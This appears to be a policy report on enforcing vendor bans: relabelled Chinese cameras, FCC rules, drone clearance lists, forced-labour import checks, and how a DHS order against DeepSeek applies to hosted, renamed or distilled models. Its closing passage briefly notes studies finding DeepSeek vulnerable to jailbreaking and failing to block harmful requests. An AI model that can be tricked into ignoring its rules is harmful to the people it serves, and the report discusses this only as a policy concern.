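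For new models, this is the result IPVM had argued for under Section 889, where the status of HiSilicon processors was open to dispute. But existing approvals stand, so a camera that the FCC approved last year can stay on sale even if it contains the same chip.

### One design under another company's name

The FCC's rules let a company put its own name on another firm's approved product without new tests, as long as the design and circuitry stay the same. The relabeller can use the original FCC ID or apply for its own. If it applies for its own, nothing in the FCC's records links the two products.

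For example, in February 2024 researchers disclosed that strangers could view private video from doorbell cameras made by Eken, a Chinese company, and an FCC commissioner publicly took up the matter. Less than two weeks later, a company called Converge Beauty obtained new FCC IDs for "electrically identical" doorbells. It did not have to submit new test reports, and Eken's employees had signed the filing. The FCC later proposed fining Eken $730,000 for false statements about its American agent, not for the relabelling.

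Eken was not on the Covered List, so this did not break a vendor ban, but a company could hide a Dahua camera the same way. An independent brand can truthfully state that it isn't on the list. It must also declare that the camera isn't covered, which would be false because relabelling doesn't change a product's status. The brand might not know the declaration is false, and the certification body would have little reason to doubt it.

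In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising test laboratories owned or controlled by listed companies or foreign adversaries. This makes the test results more trustworthy, but the tests measure radio emissions and still don't identify the manufacturer.

The FCC's 2026 proposals are more promising. Applicants would have to sign a list of every company that produced the device, and might have to disclose identical products sold under other names. Under such a rule, Converge Beauty would have had to name Eken or lie in writing. The FCC also proposes a bill of materials listing each component, its maker and where it was made. It estimates that this could cost up to $10,000 per hardware product.

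Companies disagree about whom to count as a producer. The FCC suggests counting anyone with substantial responsibility for a major stage, including design. Eagle Electronics, an American module maker, wants an exception for foreign designs that an American firm has taken over, if that firm alone controls the software updates. Telit Cinterion, another module maker, wants the definition to include whoever controls the updates, whatever the brand. Both are right to focus on updates, because a company that can still change a camera's software can do more harm than one that designed its circuit years ago and no longer has access.

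In 2027, online shops will have to show the FCC ID beside new listings for approved devices, with exceptions for small sellers and used goods. A marketplace that never handles the product only has to check that the ID is genuine. The seller must certify that the ID belongs to the device pictured, but the marketplace does not have to check this.

### The Homeland Security estimate

In early 2025 ABC News obtained a Homeland Security bulletin that seemed to show the FCC's ban failing. According to WHIO's *Internet-connected cameras made in China may be used to spy*, which carried the ABC report, the bulletin estimated that 12,000 Chinese-made cameras were in use at hundreds of critical-infrastructure organisations in early 2024. It also estimated that the number on American networks had grown by up to 40 percent in a year, probably because of white-labelling.

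ABC does not explain how the department made either estimate. If analysts scanned the internet for cameras, the total could have risen because the scan improved or because more owners connected old cameras. The growth figure also seems to cover American networks in general, while the 12,000 cameras are in critical infrastructure, so we can't conclude that infrastructure operators added 3,400 cameras that year.

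White-labelling is a plausible cause of the growth, but the figures don't establish it. In 2023 and 2024, shops could still lawfully sell older Hikvision and Dahua models under those brand names. "Chinese-made" may also include manufacturers not on the Covered List. Either could have caused the growth without any relabelling. The department may also have missed some relabelled cameras, since the bulletin called for wider use of tools that recognise them.

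The estimate is reasonable evidence that the 2022 rules did not quickly reduce the number of Chinese cameras in use, which is unsurprising because the rules left old models on sale. It is a poor measure of how many relabelled cameras got past the FCC. Measuring that would require opening a sample of newly approved cameras to identify who made them, and nobody appears to have published such a study.

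According to the bulletin, Chinese-made cameras at an American oil and gas company were communicating in March 2024 with servers in China, including one possibly associated with state-sponsored hackers.

### Bans by country of manufacture

Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of goods by where they are made. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes this as a shift beyond specific high-risk suppliers. The FCC started with foreign-made drones and their critical components, then added routers in March 2026. On 28 July it added power inverters, which convert the output of solar panels and batteries (FCC, 2026). The list now also includes advanced robotics devices, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

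Relabelling a foreign-made router does not get it past this kind of ban, because the brand is irrelevant. The drone listing goes further for the Chinese makers DJI and Autel. Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* explains that the listing doesn't name the two companies but refers to a provision of the fiscal 2025 defence act that covers the communications and video equipment they produce.

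However, a seller can lie about where a product was made. In July 2026 the FCC moved to revoke approvals held by Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming that its drones were American-made. The FCC found out only because the company had named an American assembler, which denied assembling them. The rules did not require Odyssey to name an assembler, so a more careful applicant could have made the same claim without giving the FCC a company to check with.

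These bans are also much less selective than a vendor ban, since they treat a router from an allied country like one from China. The Defense Department or Homeland Security can exempt a product through a "conditional approval", which Netgear, Adtran and Amazon have obtained for routers. Models that the FCC approved before their category was listed may stay on sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

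The result is a patchwork, and a shop would have to know a product's history to apply it:

| Product | May an American shop sell it, as of December 2026? |
|---|---|
| A new Hikvision camera model | No, because the FCC has approved no plan |
| A Hikvision model approved before November 2022 | Yes, except for named uses such as public safety |
| A Huawei router approved before November 2022 | No |
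| Another brand's new camera with a HiSilicon chip | No |
| The same camera, approved in 2025 | Yes |
| A new Dahua model with another brand's label and FCC ID | No, but the FCC may not notice |
| A Taiwanese-made router approved in 2025 | Yes |
| A new Taiwanese-made router | Only with a conditional approval |

### Kaspersky: banning resale and integration by name

The Commerce Department took a different approach in June 2024, when it banned the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus software to Americans. Its decision, which the FCC quotes, named "third-party entities that integrate" the software into other hardware and software as part of the risk. The ban therefore covered resale and integration from the start, including products that contained Kaspersky's scanner but carried another company's name. The FCC added equipment with integrated Kaspersky software to its Covered List the same year.

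By contrast, the FCC took until October 2025 to cover radio modules from listed companies, and another year to cover chips. The gap was foreseeable, since manufacturers had long bought parts from one another.

The Commerce Department also had an advantage that camera regulators lack. A Dahua camera keeps recording for years without any help from Dahua, but antivirus software needs constant updates, and the order prohibited Kaspersky from supplying them to American customers from 29 September 2024. The ban could therefore affect copies that people had already installed, without anyone having to find them.

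This doesn't prove that every integrated copy is gone. There appears to be no public count of products that contained Kaspersky's software, and a company that embedded it without disclosing it would be as hard to identify as one that relabels cameras.

### India: testing every camera

India requires security certification for internet-connected cameras. The rules first covered government purchases, and officials then extended them to all cameras sold in the country, according to Counterpoint Research's *CCTV Firms Brace for Disruption as India Tightens Regulations*. After several changes to the timetable, the government has effectively barred the manufacture, import or sale of uncertified cameras since 1 April 2026, the trade magazine Electronics For You reports.

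Testers check whether a camera resists tampering, encrypts its communications and protects its firmware, and in several cases they simulate an attack. Manufacturers must also disclose the country of origin of key components, including the main chips, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other*.

This design handles white-labelling better than the American one. Testers examine the device itself, whereas an American laboratory measures only its radio emissions. A relabelled Dahua camera keeps its original firmware, so it should fail the same tests whichever company applies. But testers examine only a sample, and a factory could later change the firmware or the chip. Older analogue cameras appear to be outside the rules, according to the trade publication asmag.

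The government may also be running an unannounced vendor ban. Free Press Journal's *India’s New CCTV Component Norms May End Chinese Presence From Market* (2026) summarises an Economic Times report in which industry executives say the government refuses to certify Hikvision, Dahua and TP-Link products, as well as cameras with Chinese chipsets. If they are right, a secure Chinese camera could be refused certification for reasons unrelated to the tests.

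The effect on the market looks large, but the evidence so far is mostly predictions and industry accounts. Counterpoint described upheaval as brands faced changing their product ranges or moving supply chains to India. CP Plus, a large Indian manufacturer, predicted growth as buyers turned to domestic brands, though it stands to gain from the rules. A better measure would be sales by brand before and after April 2026, with relabelled cameras counted under their real manufacturers.

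### Cost, shortage and protection for domestic makers

Dealers told the FCC that the ban on older models would hurt them. One said all of its annual revenue came from Hikvision, and another reported $500,000 of Hikvision inventory. Twenty-two commenters sent versions of the same letter. The FCC answered that security outweighed these losses and that other suppliers were available. It was probably right about the alternatives, although they tend to cost more. Limiting the ban to named uses should also spare these dealers much of the damage, but it would leave the cameras on sale.

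The FCC's cost estimate for the July 2026 rules is incomplete. The agency estimates at most $300 million in one-off costs and under $40 million a year after that, but its calculations cover only the work of showing FCC IDs online. It did not estimate the cost of redesigning products to remove banned chips, and says it is unclear which companies would have to do so. It expects few to, because many manufacturers have already dropped the listed suppliers, which is plausible after years of procurement bans.

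Shortages are a more serious objection to country-based bans. Within three months of listing foreign routers, the FCC was granting one-year waivers that let companies change the hardware in models it had already approved. It cited unavoidable supply-chain shortages and the need to keep broadband available. It also had to waive a rule that would have blocked security updates for older drones and routers, and that waiver now runs until 2029. In October it exempted Intel's foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

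Critics can fairly call some of this protectionism. The FCC acknowledges that recent listings are based partly on dependence on foreign suppliers, which is a different concern from spying. Reducing that dependence may be sensible, but it gives officials a reason to keep out products that pose no particular security risk. It also makes exemptions valuable, because a router maker that can't get one must build in the United States or stop launching new models there, while a competitor with one can carry on.

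## Which ways of checking where a product came from have worked?

The checks that have worked best examine the product itself, and the seller loses money until someone resolves any doubt about where it came from. The Pentagon's list of cleared drones works this way, and the American law against goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang partly does. Both have caught problems that didn't appear in sellers' paperwork, but at considerable cost to honest sellers. Nobody has measured how much still gets past them.

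| Check | What it examines | Who examines it | Who loses while there is doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's declaration | What the seller already knows | The seller | The buyer |
| Approved-product list | One configuration of one product, inside and out | An outside assessor, then officials | The vendor, who cannot sell yet |
| Teardown and firmware analysis | Chips, circuit boards and code | Whoever buys a sample | Usually the buyer |
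| Covert marking | Whether a delivered item came from a particular foreign shipment | Customs officers | The government, which must prove its case |
| Reversed burden of proof | Records from raw material to finished product | Customs officers | The importer, whose goods wait at the port |
| Isotope test | Where a natural material such as cotton grew | A laboratory | Whoever needs the result |
| Testing and marking of microchips | Whether a chip is genuine, and who supplied it | Distributors and a military laboratory | The distributor |
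| Hardware bill of materials | The supplier's own list of parts | Nobody, unless the buyer arranges it | The buyer |

### The Pentagon's list of cleared drones

In the fiscal 2020 defence act, Congress barred the Defense Department from buying drones from China and certain other countries. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, responded in 2020 with the Blue UAS (unmanned aircraft system) List of drones that units could safely buy. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees the department's contractors, took over the list in December 2025 and calls it the Blue List.

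*DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026) explains that a vendor usually starts by submitting a checklist through the list's website. The vendor then hires an assessor that DCMA recognises, who reports on whether the company and the drone comply with the law. *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* (Inside Unmanned Systems) reports that DCMA recognises six assessors and that the process adds three checks that no statute requires. A defence counterintelligence agency investigates who owns and controls the manufacturer. The assessor takes the drone apart and compares its components with the parts list the vendor submitted. Finally, a cyber assessment covers passwords, configuration and firmware.

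The teardowns have turned up wiped chips of unknown origin, counterfeit parts and Chinese components, including ground-control equipment that met each requirement as written. The cyber assessments find about ten vulnerabilities per drone on average. The teardown results are good evidence that opening a product adds information beyond the vendor's parts list, because these vendors had already listed their parts and had every reason to get the list right before paying for an inspection. But nobody appears to have published how many drones failed, so the error rate of the vendors' lists is unknown.

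By 19 November 2025, over 39 drones and 165 components had been cleared for the Blue UAS list, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU's Blue UAS List To Transition to DCMA* (2025), and 81 companies had joined since it began. One vendor that Kaneshiro interviewed filed its papers in September 2025 and was on the list by late July 2026, a wait of less than eleven months. This is a single case, and DCMA chose to publicise it.

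DCMA is trying to shorten the wait by clearing parts as well as whole drones. Under a process it was still testing, a military unit sponsors a drone, officials check every component against the list of cleared parts, and an assessor examines only the unlisted ones. A drone built mostly from cleared parts may have only one or two left to examine.

The list is also easy to use. Officials who control flights at one base told DCMA staff that they let a drone fly if it was on the list and refused it otherwise. They didn't need to know anything about flight controllers or Chinese corporate structures.

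### What the list misses and what it costs

In late 2025 several sources told DefenseScoop, a defence technology outlet, that most of the cleared drones had motors from China. The assessors could clear these drones because Congress had restricted only parts that store or transmit data, which motors do not do, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's growing list of 'made in America' drones has a loophole* (2025) explains. A former senior defence official put the price of a small Chinese motor at $12 to $25 and an American one at $100 to $225. For a drone with four motors, using American motors would add at least $300.

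The department has since begun to deal with this through the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion commitment to buy drones. From August 2026, the programme requires motors to be assembled outside China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and DCMA intends to base the Blue List on the programme's rules. A drone that passed under the old standard could then fail, even if the drone itself hasn't changed.

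Vendors hire the assessors, so an assessor that fails too many clients might lose business. One of the assessors is the drone industry's trade association. There is no evidence that this incentive has affected any result, and the association's president openly discussed the problem of Chinese motors.

Clearance applies to one configuration, so a new radio, payload or firmware version takes the drone outside its listing until somebody reassesses it, according to the trade site DroneXL. This is sensible, because a factory could otherwise change the parts after the inspection. It also means that a drone maker with an urgent security fix may have to choose between releasing the fix and keeping its listing.

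Early buyers complained about price. The Interior Department wrote in a January 2021 memo, reported by DroneDJ (2021), that cleared drones cost 8 to 14 times as much as the aircraft it had bought before and were only 20 percent as effective for its conservation work. DroneDJ's own comparison showed a smaller gap, with the cheapest cleared model at $7,800, nearly four times the $2,100 average for government models from the Chinese maker DJI. In a separate fact sheet, the Interior Department complained that the Defense Department had never given it a written report of any data breach involving its drones.

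Interior was defending a fleet it already owned, and the list of cleared drones was new. Most of the price gap comes from the ban on Chinese drones and would exist without inspections. But buyers outside the Pentagon now face the higher prices too, because federal grants for public-safety equipment increasingly require or favour cleared drones. *White Paper Impacts Federal Restrictions On State UAS Programs*, hosted by Oregon's government, reports that the restrictions grounded Wisconsin's entire fleet. Alabama put the price of each replacement at $15,000 to $30,000.

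### Opening the product

In a teardown, the examiner removes the housing, photographs the circuit boards, reads the markings on the chips and compares the layout with products whose maker is known. In firmware analysis, the examiner copies the software out of the device's memory and searches it for company names, logos, update server addresses and stretches of code that match another manufacturer's.

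Software seems harder to disguise than hardware, as the Aventura case showed, but matching code is not conclusive. Unrelated brands often buy the same processor and use the chip maker's standard software, so their cameras can have similar components and code without coming from the same factory. Identical boards with nearly identical firmware are much stronger evidence.

When Phoenix LiDAR Systems, which makes laser scanners for drones, submitted a scanner for the Blue List, the reviewer took it apart so completely that it was not worth rebuilding, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* in Inside Unmanned Systems. During its compliance work, the company also learned that a module from a supplier in an allied country contained a small Chinese part that the supplier's documents had not fully accounted for. The part did not disqualify the scanner, and Phoenix's president, Rob Dannenberg, thought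 the supplier had made an honest mistake, but Phoenix replaced the part.

Teardowns have repeatedly identified relabelled camera models. Destroying a sample matters a great deal to a company that makes expensive scanners, but very little when the product is a $90 camera, so the main cost of checking a camera is the examiner's time. Nobody appears to have measured how often an examiner names the wrong factory.

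### Why a bill of materials needs a check

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a voluntary common format for hardware bills of materials, or parts lists, in *A Hardware Bill of Materials Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). The FCC now proposes to require these lists.

Phoenix's experience shows the weakness of these lists. The supplier didn't know about the Chinese part, so it couldn't list it. A company further down the chain would have copied the omission into its own list. Agreement between lists is therefore poor evidence when they all derive from the same supplier. Lists also go out of date, because factories substitute parts when they run short.

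A bill of materials helps inspectors, who can compare it with the opened product, and prosecutors, because a false entry is a specific false statement. Without an inspection, though, it is only a more detailed declaration by the seller. Drone makers can already call their products "NDAA compliant", after the National Defense Authorization Act, without outside approval. According to Dannenberg, engineering and construction firms doing federally funded work generally have no access to a government teardown and may get only a letter from the supplier, which even a careless company can write.

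### Following a shipment

SecurityInfoWatch's *Aventura executives arrested for fraud and money laundering in Long Island raid* reports that customs officers intercepted and marked numerous shipments to Aventura. They used invisible ink, a covert mark that works even if the seller changes every box and label.

There is no public count of other cases in which officers have used the method, or of how often it fails. It requires a suspect, a known delivery address and officers willing to wait, at public expense. It also proves only that somebody lied about where an item came from, so it would not catch a reseller who sells a relabelled Dahua camera openly described as made in China.

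### Making the importer prove it

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in 2021, shifts much of this work from the government to importers. Customs officers must presume that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a special list, involve forced labour, and must refuse them entry. To get the goods in, the importer must either show that they have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were made without forced labour.

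The reason for reversing the burden applies beyond forced labour. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of members of Congress wrote that nobody can independently and reliably audit supply chains in China (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026). An American official who wants to know which factory built a camera has a similar problem, but the importer can at least demand records from its supplier or find another one.

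The results vary greatly by period and by product:

| Goods and period | Stopped | Released | Denied entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods, June 2022 to December 2023 | 6,315 | 2,724 (43%) | 2,547 (40%) |
| Electronics only, June 2022 to September 2024 | 4,856 | 2,916 (60%) | 1,271 (26%) |

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which enforces the law, had not yet decided on the remaining shipments. The first row comes from CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023) and the second from the 2024 edition. CBP held three in five of the electronics shipments at the border and then let them in. Reuters reported that solar panels account for most of the value stopped under the law, and that companies had furloughed workers and delayed projects while panels sat at the ports.

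In fiscal 2025 officers stopped about 7,325 shipments of all kinds and released only about 6.5 percent, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Better targeting may explain part of the fall in releases, but the shipments had also become much less valuable. The electronics shipments in the table averaged about $626,000 each, whereas the 2025 average across all goods was roughly $25,000. Few importers will pay lawyers to trace a $25,000 load of car parts back to the mine, so some probably gave up on lawful goods. It isn't possible to tell from CBP's figures, because they also don't separate importers who rebutted the presumption from those who showed that the law didn't apply.

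The number of stops depends heavily on how hard officers are looking. DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote in a letter to the government that stops averaged 1,062 a month from November 2024 to March 2025 and 224 a month from April to August. They cited reports that CBP had moved resources to the new tariffs, and a report that companies had noticed and were giving less attention to forced labour. The value of stopped goods fell from $1.40 billion in 2024 to about $183 million in 2025 (JD Supra, *UFLPA Enforcement*), but forced labour in Xinjiang did not fall nearly as much.

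The law also depends on a list of names, which, like other such lists, is hard to keep current. In July 2026 the government added 43 companies, bringing the total to 187, according to ChinaTechNews' *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026). These were the first additions since January 2025, and the September letter mentioned hundreds more cases awaiting approval.

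### Testing the cotton

Customs officers can check an importer's claim about where cotton was grown by testing the cotton. Cotton plants take up carbon, hydrogen and other elements from their surroundings, and the proportions of these elements' isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) vary from place to place. A laboratory measures the proportions in the cotton and compares them with those in reference samples from known regions.

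CBP tested 86 items of clothing and footwear in three batches from 2022, and 13 were consistent with Xinjiang cotton, according to Reuters figures repeated by the Daily Caller News Foundation. In the May 2023 batch, 10 of 37 were, the clothing trade publication Just Style reported. CBP did not explain how it chose the items, so these figures are not estimates of how much banned cotton reaches American shops, but they do show that goods with Xinjiang cotton were still turning up after the law took effect.

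The testing cost $1.3 million, or about $15,000 an item, according to Barnabi's *Testing reveals cotton sourced from forced labor in China available for purchase*. Thomson Reuters notes that CBP announced in November 2024 that it was expanding its own testing capacity at three laboratories. This may lower the price.

A study by two testing companies, Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, compared test results with the paperwork. Just Style reported that 57 percent of the samples that tested positive for Xinjiang cotton came with claims of American origin, and about two-thirds were blends. Both companies sell tests, so their choice of samples deserves some suspicion. Blends are a problem in any case, because a mill can mix a little Xinjiang cotton into an otherwise accurately labelled shipment, and a test of the finished shirt won't show which supplier did the mixing.

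Isotope tests wouldn't help with cameras, because a camera's metal, plastic and silicon come from many places, and knowing where the raw materials came from would not identify the factory.

### Marks on military microchips

Military buyers of microchips worry mainly about counterfeits, such as old chips cleaned up and sold as new. In 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the armed forces' spare parts, began requiring suppliers to mark microchips with plant DNA that a laboratory could later read. The agency knew of only one source for the technology, Applied DNA Sciences (Defense Logistics Agency, 2012). Each distributor needed its own DNA signature, and setup cost more than $50,000, according to *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components*, on the website of the distributor AERI. The agency began to reimburse distributors.

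The Defense Logistics Agency stopped requiring suppliers to mark parts in December 2014, and its own laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, took over the marking. According to Circuits Assembly, the agency said this would cut costs and bring in more suppliers. Distributors still had to test parts under procedures in line with AS6081, an industry standard for detecting counterfeits. The marking continued, but in April 2026 the agency asked companies for alternatives that would meet or exceed it (Defense Logistics Agency, 2026).

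The agency doesn't appear to have published how many counterfeits the marks have exposed, so it is hard to judge whether they were worth the money. The episode does show how expensive it is to make every supplier buy the same equipment when one laboratory could do the work.

The marks would do little to enforce a vendor ban anyway. They let the agency trace a chip to the vendor that sold it, but that vendor may not know the chip's full history. The tests look for falsely marked parts, so a Chinese memory chip marked with its real maker's name would pass.

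### A town buys 40 cameras

Suppose a town must not buy anything Section 889 covers, and a reseller offers it 40 dome cameras under an American brand. Dahua built the cameras, but the reseller doesn't know that.

| Check | What the town would learn | Cost to the town | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller's declaration | The brand on the box | Nothing | With the bid |
| Written question to the brand | The factory, if the brand answers honestly | An email | Before the order |
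| Search by FCC ID | Who holds the approval, for models with a radio | A few minutes | Before the order |
| Bill of materials | The parts the brand knows about | Perhaps a bidder who refuses | Before the order |
| Approved list | Whether anybody has cleared this exact model | Minutes, if a list existed | Before the order |
| Teardown of one sample | Probably that Dahua built it | One camera and a laboratory's fee | Before the order |
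| Refund clause in the contract | Nothing directly, but the seller has a reason to ask | Possibly a higher price | After a discovery |
| Covert marking | Little, since nobody has lied about the country | A federal investigation | Months later, if ever |

A town can first ask the brand in writing which factory made the product, since asking is almost free. Amcrest, for example, readily told reporters that its equipment did not comply with the ban. If a brand won't name its factory, the town can buy from another brand.

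The teardown is the only check here that doesn't rely on somebody's honesty. At about $90 each, the price of a basic Hikvision dome, the 40 cameras would cost $3,600. Similar cameras from Canadian, Japanese or South Korean makers would cost at least $7,200. Camera teardowns have no standard price, but if a laboratory charged $2,000, the fee and the lost camera would use up more than half of the $3,600 saving. A single town would do better to buy the more expensive brand and skip the test.

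If 50 towns bought the same model through one cooperative contract and shared the test result, the laboratory's fee would come to $40 per town, or a dollar per camera. The public body that runs the contract is therefore the right one to order the test.

It should also open a few cameras after delivery. If all 40 came from Dahua, opening any one of them would be enough to find out. If the reseller had mixed ten Dahua cameras in with 30 others, opening one at random would find a Dahua camera 25 percent of the time, and opening three would find at least one about 59 percent of the time.

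### What the better checks have in common

The checks that caught something all relied on evidence the seller could not easily alter, such as a chip on a board, a logo in the firmware, the isotopes in a shirt or a hidden mark, and all involved someone other than the seller examining it. Who pays for the check seems to matter less, since drone assessors work for the vendors and still find Chinese parts.

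How many sellers a check can cover depends on who bears the loss. Covert marking leaves the burden on the government, so each suspect needs a separate investigation. The drone list and the Xinjiang law reach many more companies because the seller has to act first. Making the seller act first isn't enough by itself. The Xinjiang law's results fell by more than three-quarters within months when officers stopped fewer shipments, and the cotton tests found banned fibre despite the presumption.

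A check is also much more useful if other buyers can reuse its result. A base that checks a drone against the list benefits from an ownership review, a teardown and a cyber assessment without having to do them itself. Reuse is safe only if the result applies to an exact configuration and somebody checks again when the parts change.

This evidence comes from a few programmes, none of them designed as an experiment. None has a published estimate of what it misses, and the two strongest operate where the government controls either the purchase or the border. A school district buying from a catalogue controls neither, so it would need someone else to check.

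## What does a ban on an AI model cover?

A ban on an AI model covers the developer's own app and website. Other companies can run, alter and rename the model, and most rules so far don't make clear how much of that they forbid.

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run, alter and rename. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, offers an app that runs on its own servers and also publishes weights. An American agency can therefore use a DeepSeek model without contacting DeepSeek.

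### The American order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. It acted under the 2018 supply-chain act, which lets officials issue orders that name a company. The government did not publish the order in the Federal Register until 20 October. The fullest account is *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a news site that covers AI and surveillance.

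Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". According to Bot Mutiny, only the removal requirement mentions third-party products. Under a literal reading, an agency could buy an American chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights but would then have to remove it immediately. DHS almost certainly meant to bar the purchase too.

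DHS's reasons are mostly about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the state wide access to private companies' systems, and an employee's questions to the chatbot could reveal what a government programme is doing. The order also cites research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

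An agency could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's "issuance". The deadline was 22 September if the 60 days began on 24 July, four weeks before the public saw the order, or 19 December if they began on publication. Agencies presumably received the order in July, so the delay in publishing it matters more to contractors.

Contractors faced a similar delay with the first order under the act, which excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence work. The order took effect on 11 July 2025, but the government did not post it in its contractor database until 18 September, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). Another law firm, PilieroMazza, explained that the standard contract clause barred contractors from supplying an excluded company's products and from using them to perform the contract. The clause did not define "use", and National Law Review said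 that contractors could only speculate about its meaning.

That doubt is more serious with a chatbot than with Acronis's software, which a company's IT department would normally install and record. An engineer who asks DeepSeek's free chatbot to check a calculation for a federal project may be using an excluded product, and the employer may never find out.

### Six cases

Bot Mutiny reports no definition of "implementations". The word most naturally means a working copy of a DeepSeek model that somebody else runs or builds into a product. That fits the rest of the order, which uses "DeepSeek-hosted instances" for the company's own service. But "developed using" could also describe a product whose makers merely had help from a DeepSeek model.

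| Case | Does the wording reach it? | Does the agency's data go to China? | Could the agency tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the name and the network traffic |
| DeepSeek's weights run by an American cloud company | Almost certainly | No | Yes, if the company names the model |
| A renamed model made from DeepSeek's weights | Probably | No, if it runs in the United States | Not from the name |
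| An American model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Only on a literal reading | No | Only from the developer's records |
| Software whose code DeepSeek wrote | Only on a literal reading | No, though the programmer's questions may have | Hardly ever |
| A model that uses a method from a DeepSeek paper | Probably not | No | Often, from the developer's technical reports |

DHS probably had mainly in mind American cloud companies that run DeepSeek's weights. An agency's questions stay on the company's servers, so DHS's worries about Chinese servers and Chinese law mostly fall away, but its worry about the models themselves remains. DHS encourages agencies to watch for unusual traffic until they have removed everything. This should expose the app, but not DeepSeek's weights on an American server, because that traffic looks like any other visit to an American cloud company. *DHS orders federal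 agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) accordingly describes third-party versions as a major tracking challenge.

The closest parallel to a relabelled camera is a derivative model, which a company makes by further training, merging or compressing another model. Suppose an American firm trains DeepSeek's weights further on court documents and sells the result under its own name as a legal assistant. The firm developed its product using DeepSeek's weights, so the order should cover it.

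It is less clear whether a ban still applies when the firm merges DeepSeek's weights with those of three other models. Section 889 has a threshold, which is whether the banned part is a "substantial or essential component", but Bot Mutiny mentions no such threshold for merged models. The buyer sees only the new name, and whether a test could identify DeepSeek's model is a separate question.

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. An American model distilled from DeepSeek's answers contains none of DeepSeek's weights, but its makers used a DeepSeek model to develop it. Text that DeepSeek's models wrote is also scattered across the web, where other developers may unknowingly collect it for training. A literal reading could therefore cover a large share of new American models, which DHS can't have intended.

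Distillation also happens in the other direction. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from leading American models. On the literal reading, DeepSeek's models would be products developed using American ones. The DHS order does not cite the advisory.

If a programmer at an American software company asks DeepSeek to write part of a program, the finished program contains no AI model and sends nothing to DeepSeek. The code might have security holes, but so might code from any source, and the usual remedy is to review it. The order would be almost impossible to enforce in such cases, because finished code rarely shows who or what wrote it.

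A training method is even further removed. DeepSeek published GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several of its own answers to the same question, and developers elsewhere can write their own version. An implementation is normally a working version of an idea, so the idea alone should fall outside the order. A developer who copied DeepSeek's published code would have a weaker defence.

DHS could remove most of the doubt by defining the ban to cover any product that contains weights descended from a DeepSeek model. That definition would include the cloud service and the legal assistant, and exclude distilled models, generated code and published methods. Agencies would still depend on vendors to disclose a model's origin, as they do with cameras, but honest vendors would know what to disclose.

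### How other rules describe the same thing

Other restrictions on DeepSeek differ in what they name, and the difference matters most for weights that run on an American server.

| Rule | What it names | DeepSeek's weights on an American server |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order, 2026 | DeepSeek's products, and third-party products developed using "implementations" | Almost certainly covered |
| Ban on intelligence agencies' systems | The DeepSeek application "or any successor application or service" | Doubtful |
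| Senate bill for all executive agencies | The application or a successor from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, or a company it owns | Doubtful |
| Virginia's order, 2025 | DeepSeek's AI on state devices and networks | Arguably covered, but hard to detect |

Congress passed a law in December 2025 banning DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision of this kind. The provision covers systems that contractors run for the agencies, with exceptions for national security and research. The word "successor" covers a change of name by DeepSeek, but it doesn't obviously cover an American company's service that runs the same weights.

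The Senate bill, which Congress doesn't appear to have passed, adds a test of ownership. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer or a company it owns. This would include the same chatbot sold by a new Chinese company that High Flyer set up. Like every ban based on affiliation, the bill may not cover versions run by American firms that download DeepSeek's weights, because High Flyer does not own those firms, but a lawyer could argue that what they run still comes from High Flyer's subsidiary.

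States moved earlier and mostly regulated devices. On 11 February 2025, Virginia's governor adopted an order that covers state networks and devices the state owns or leases, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Inside Global Tech (2025), a law firm's blog, quotes the order as barring anyone from using DeepSeek's AI over the state's wireless networks, which would include visitors on a guest connection. It also reports that lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would extend to "other Chinese AI models" on state devices.

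Virginia based its order partly on studies that found DeepSeek sent data unencrypted, failed to block harmful requests and was vulnerable to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The lack of encryption is a fault in the app, and it would not recur if an American cloud company hosted the model. The other two faults are in the model itself, so they would remain on any server unless somebody trained or filtered them out.

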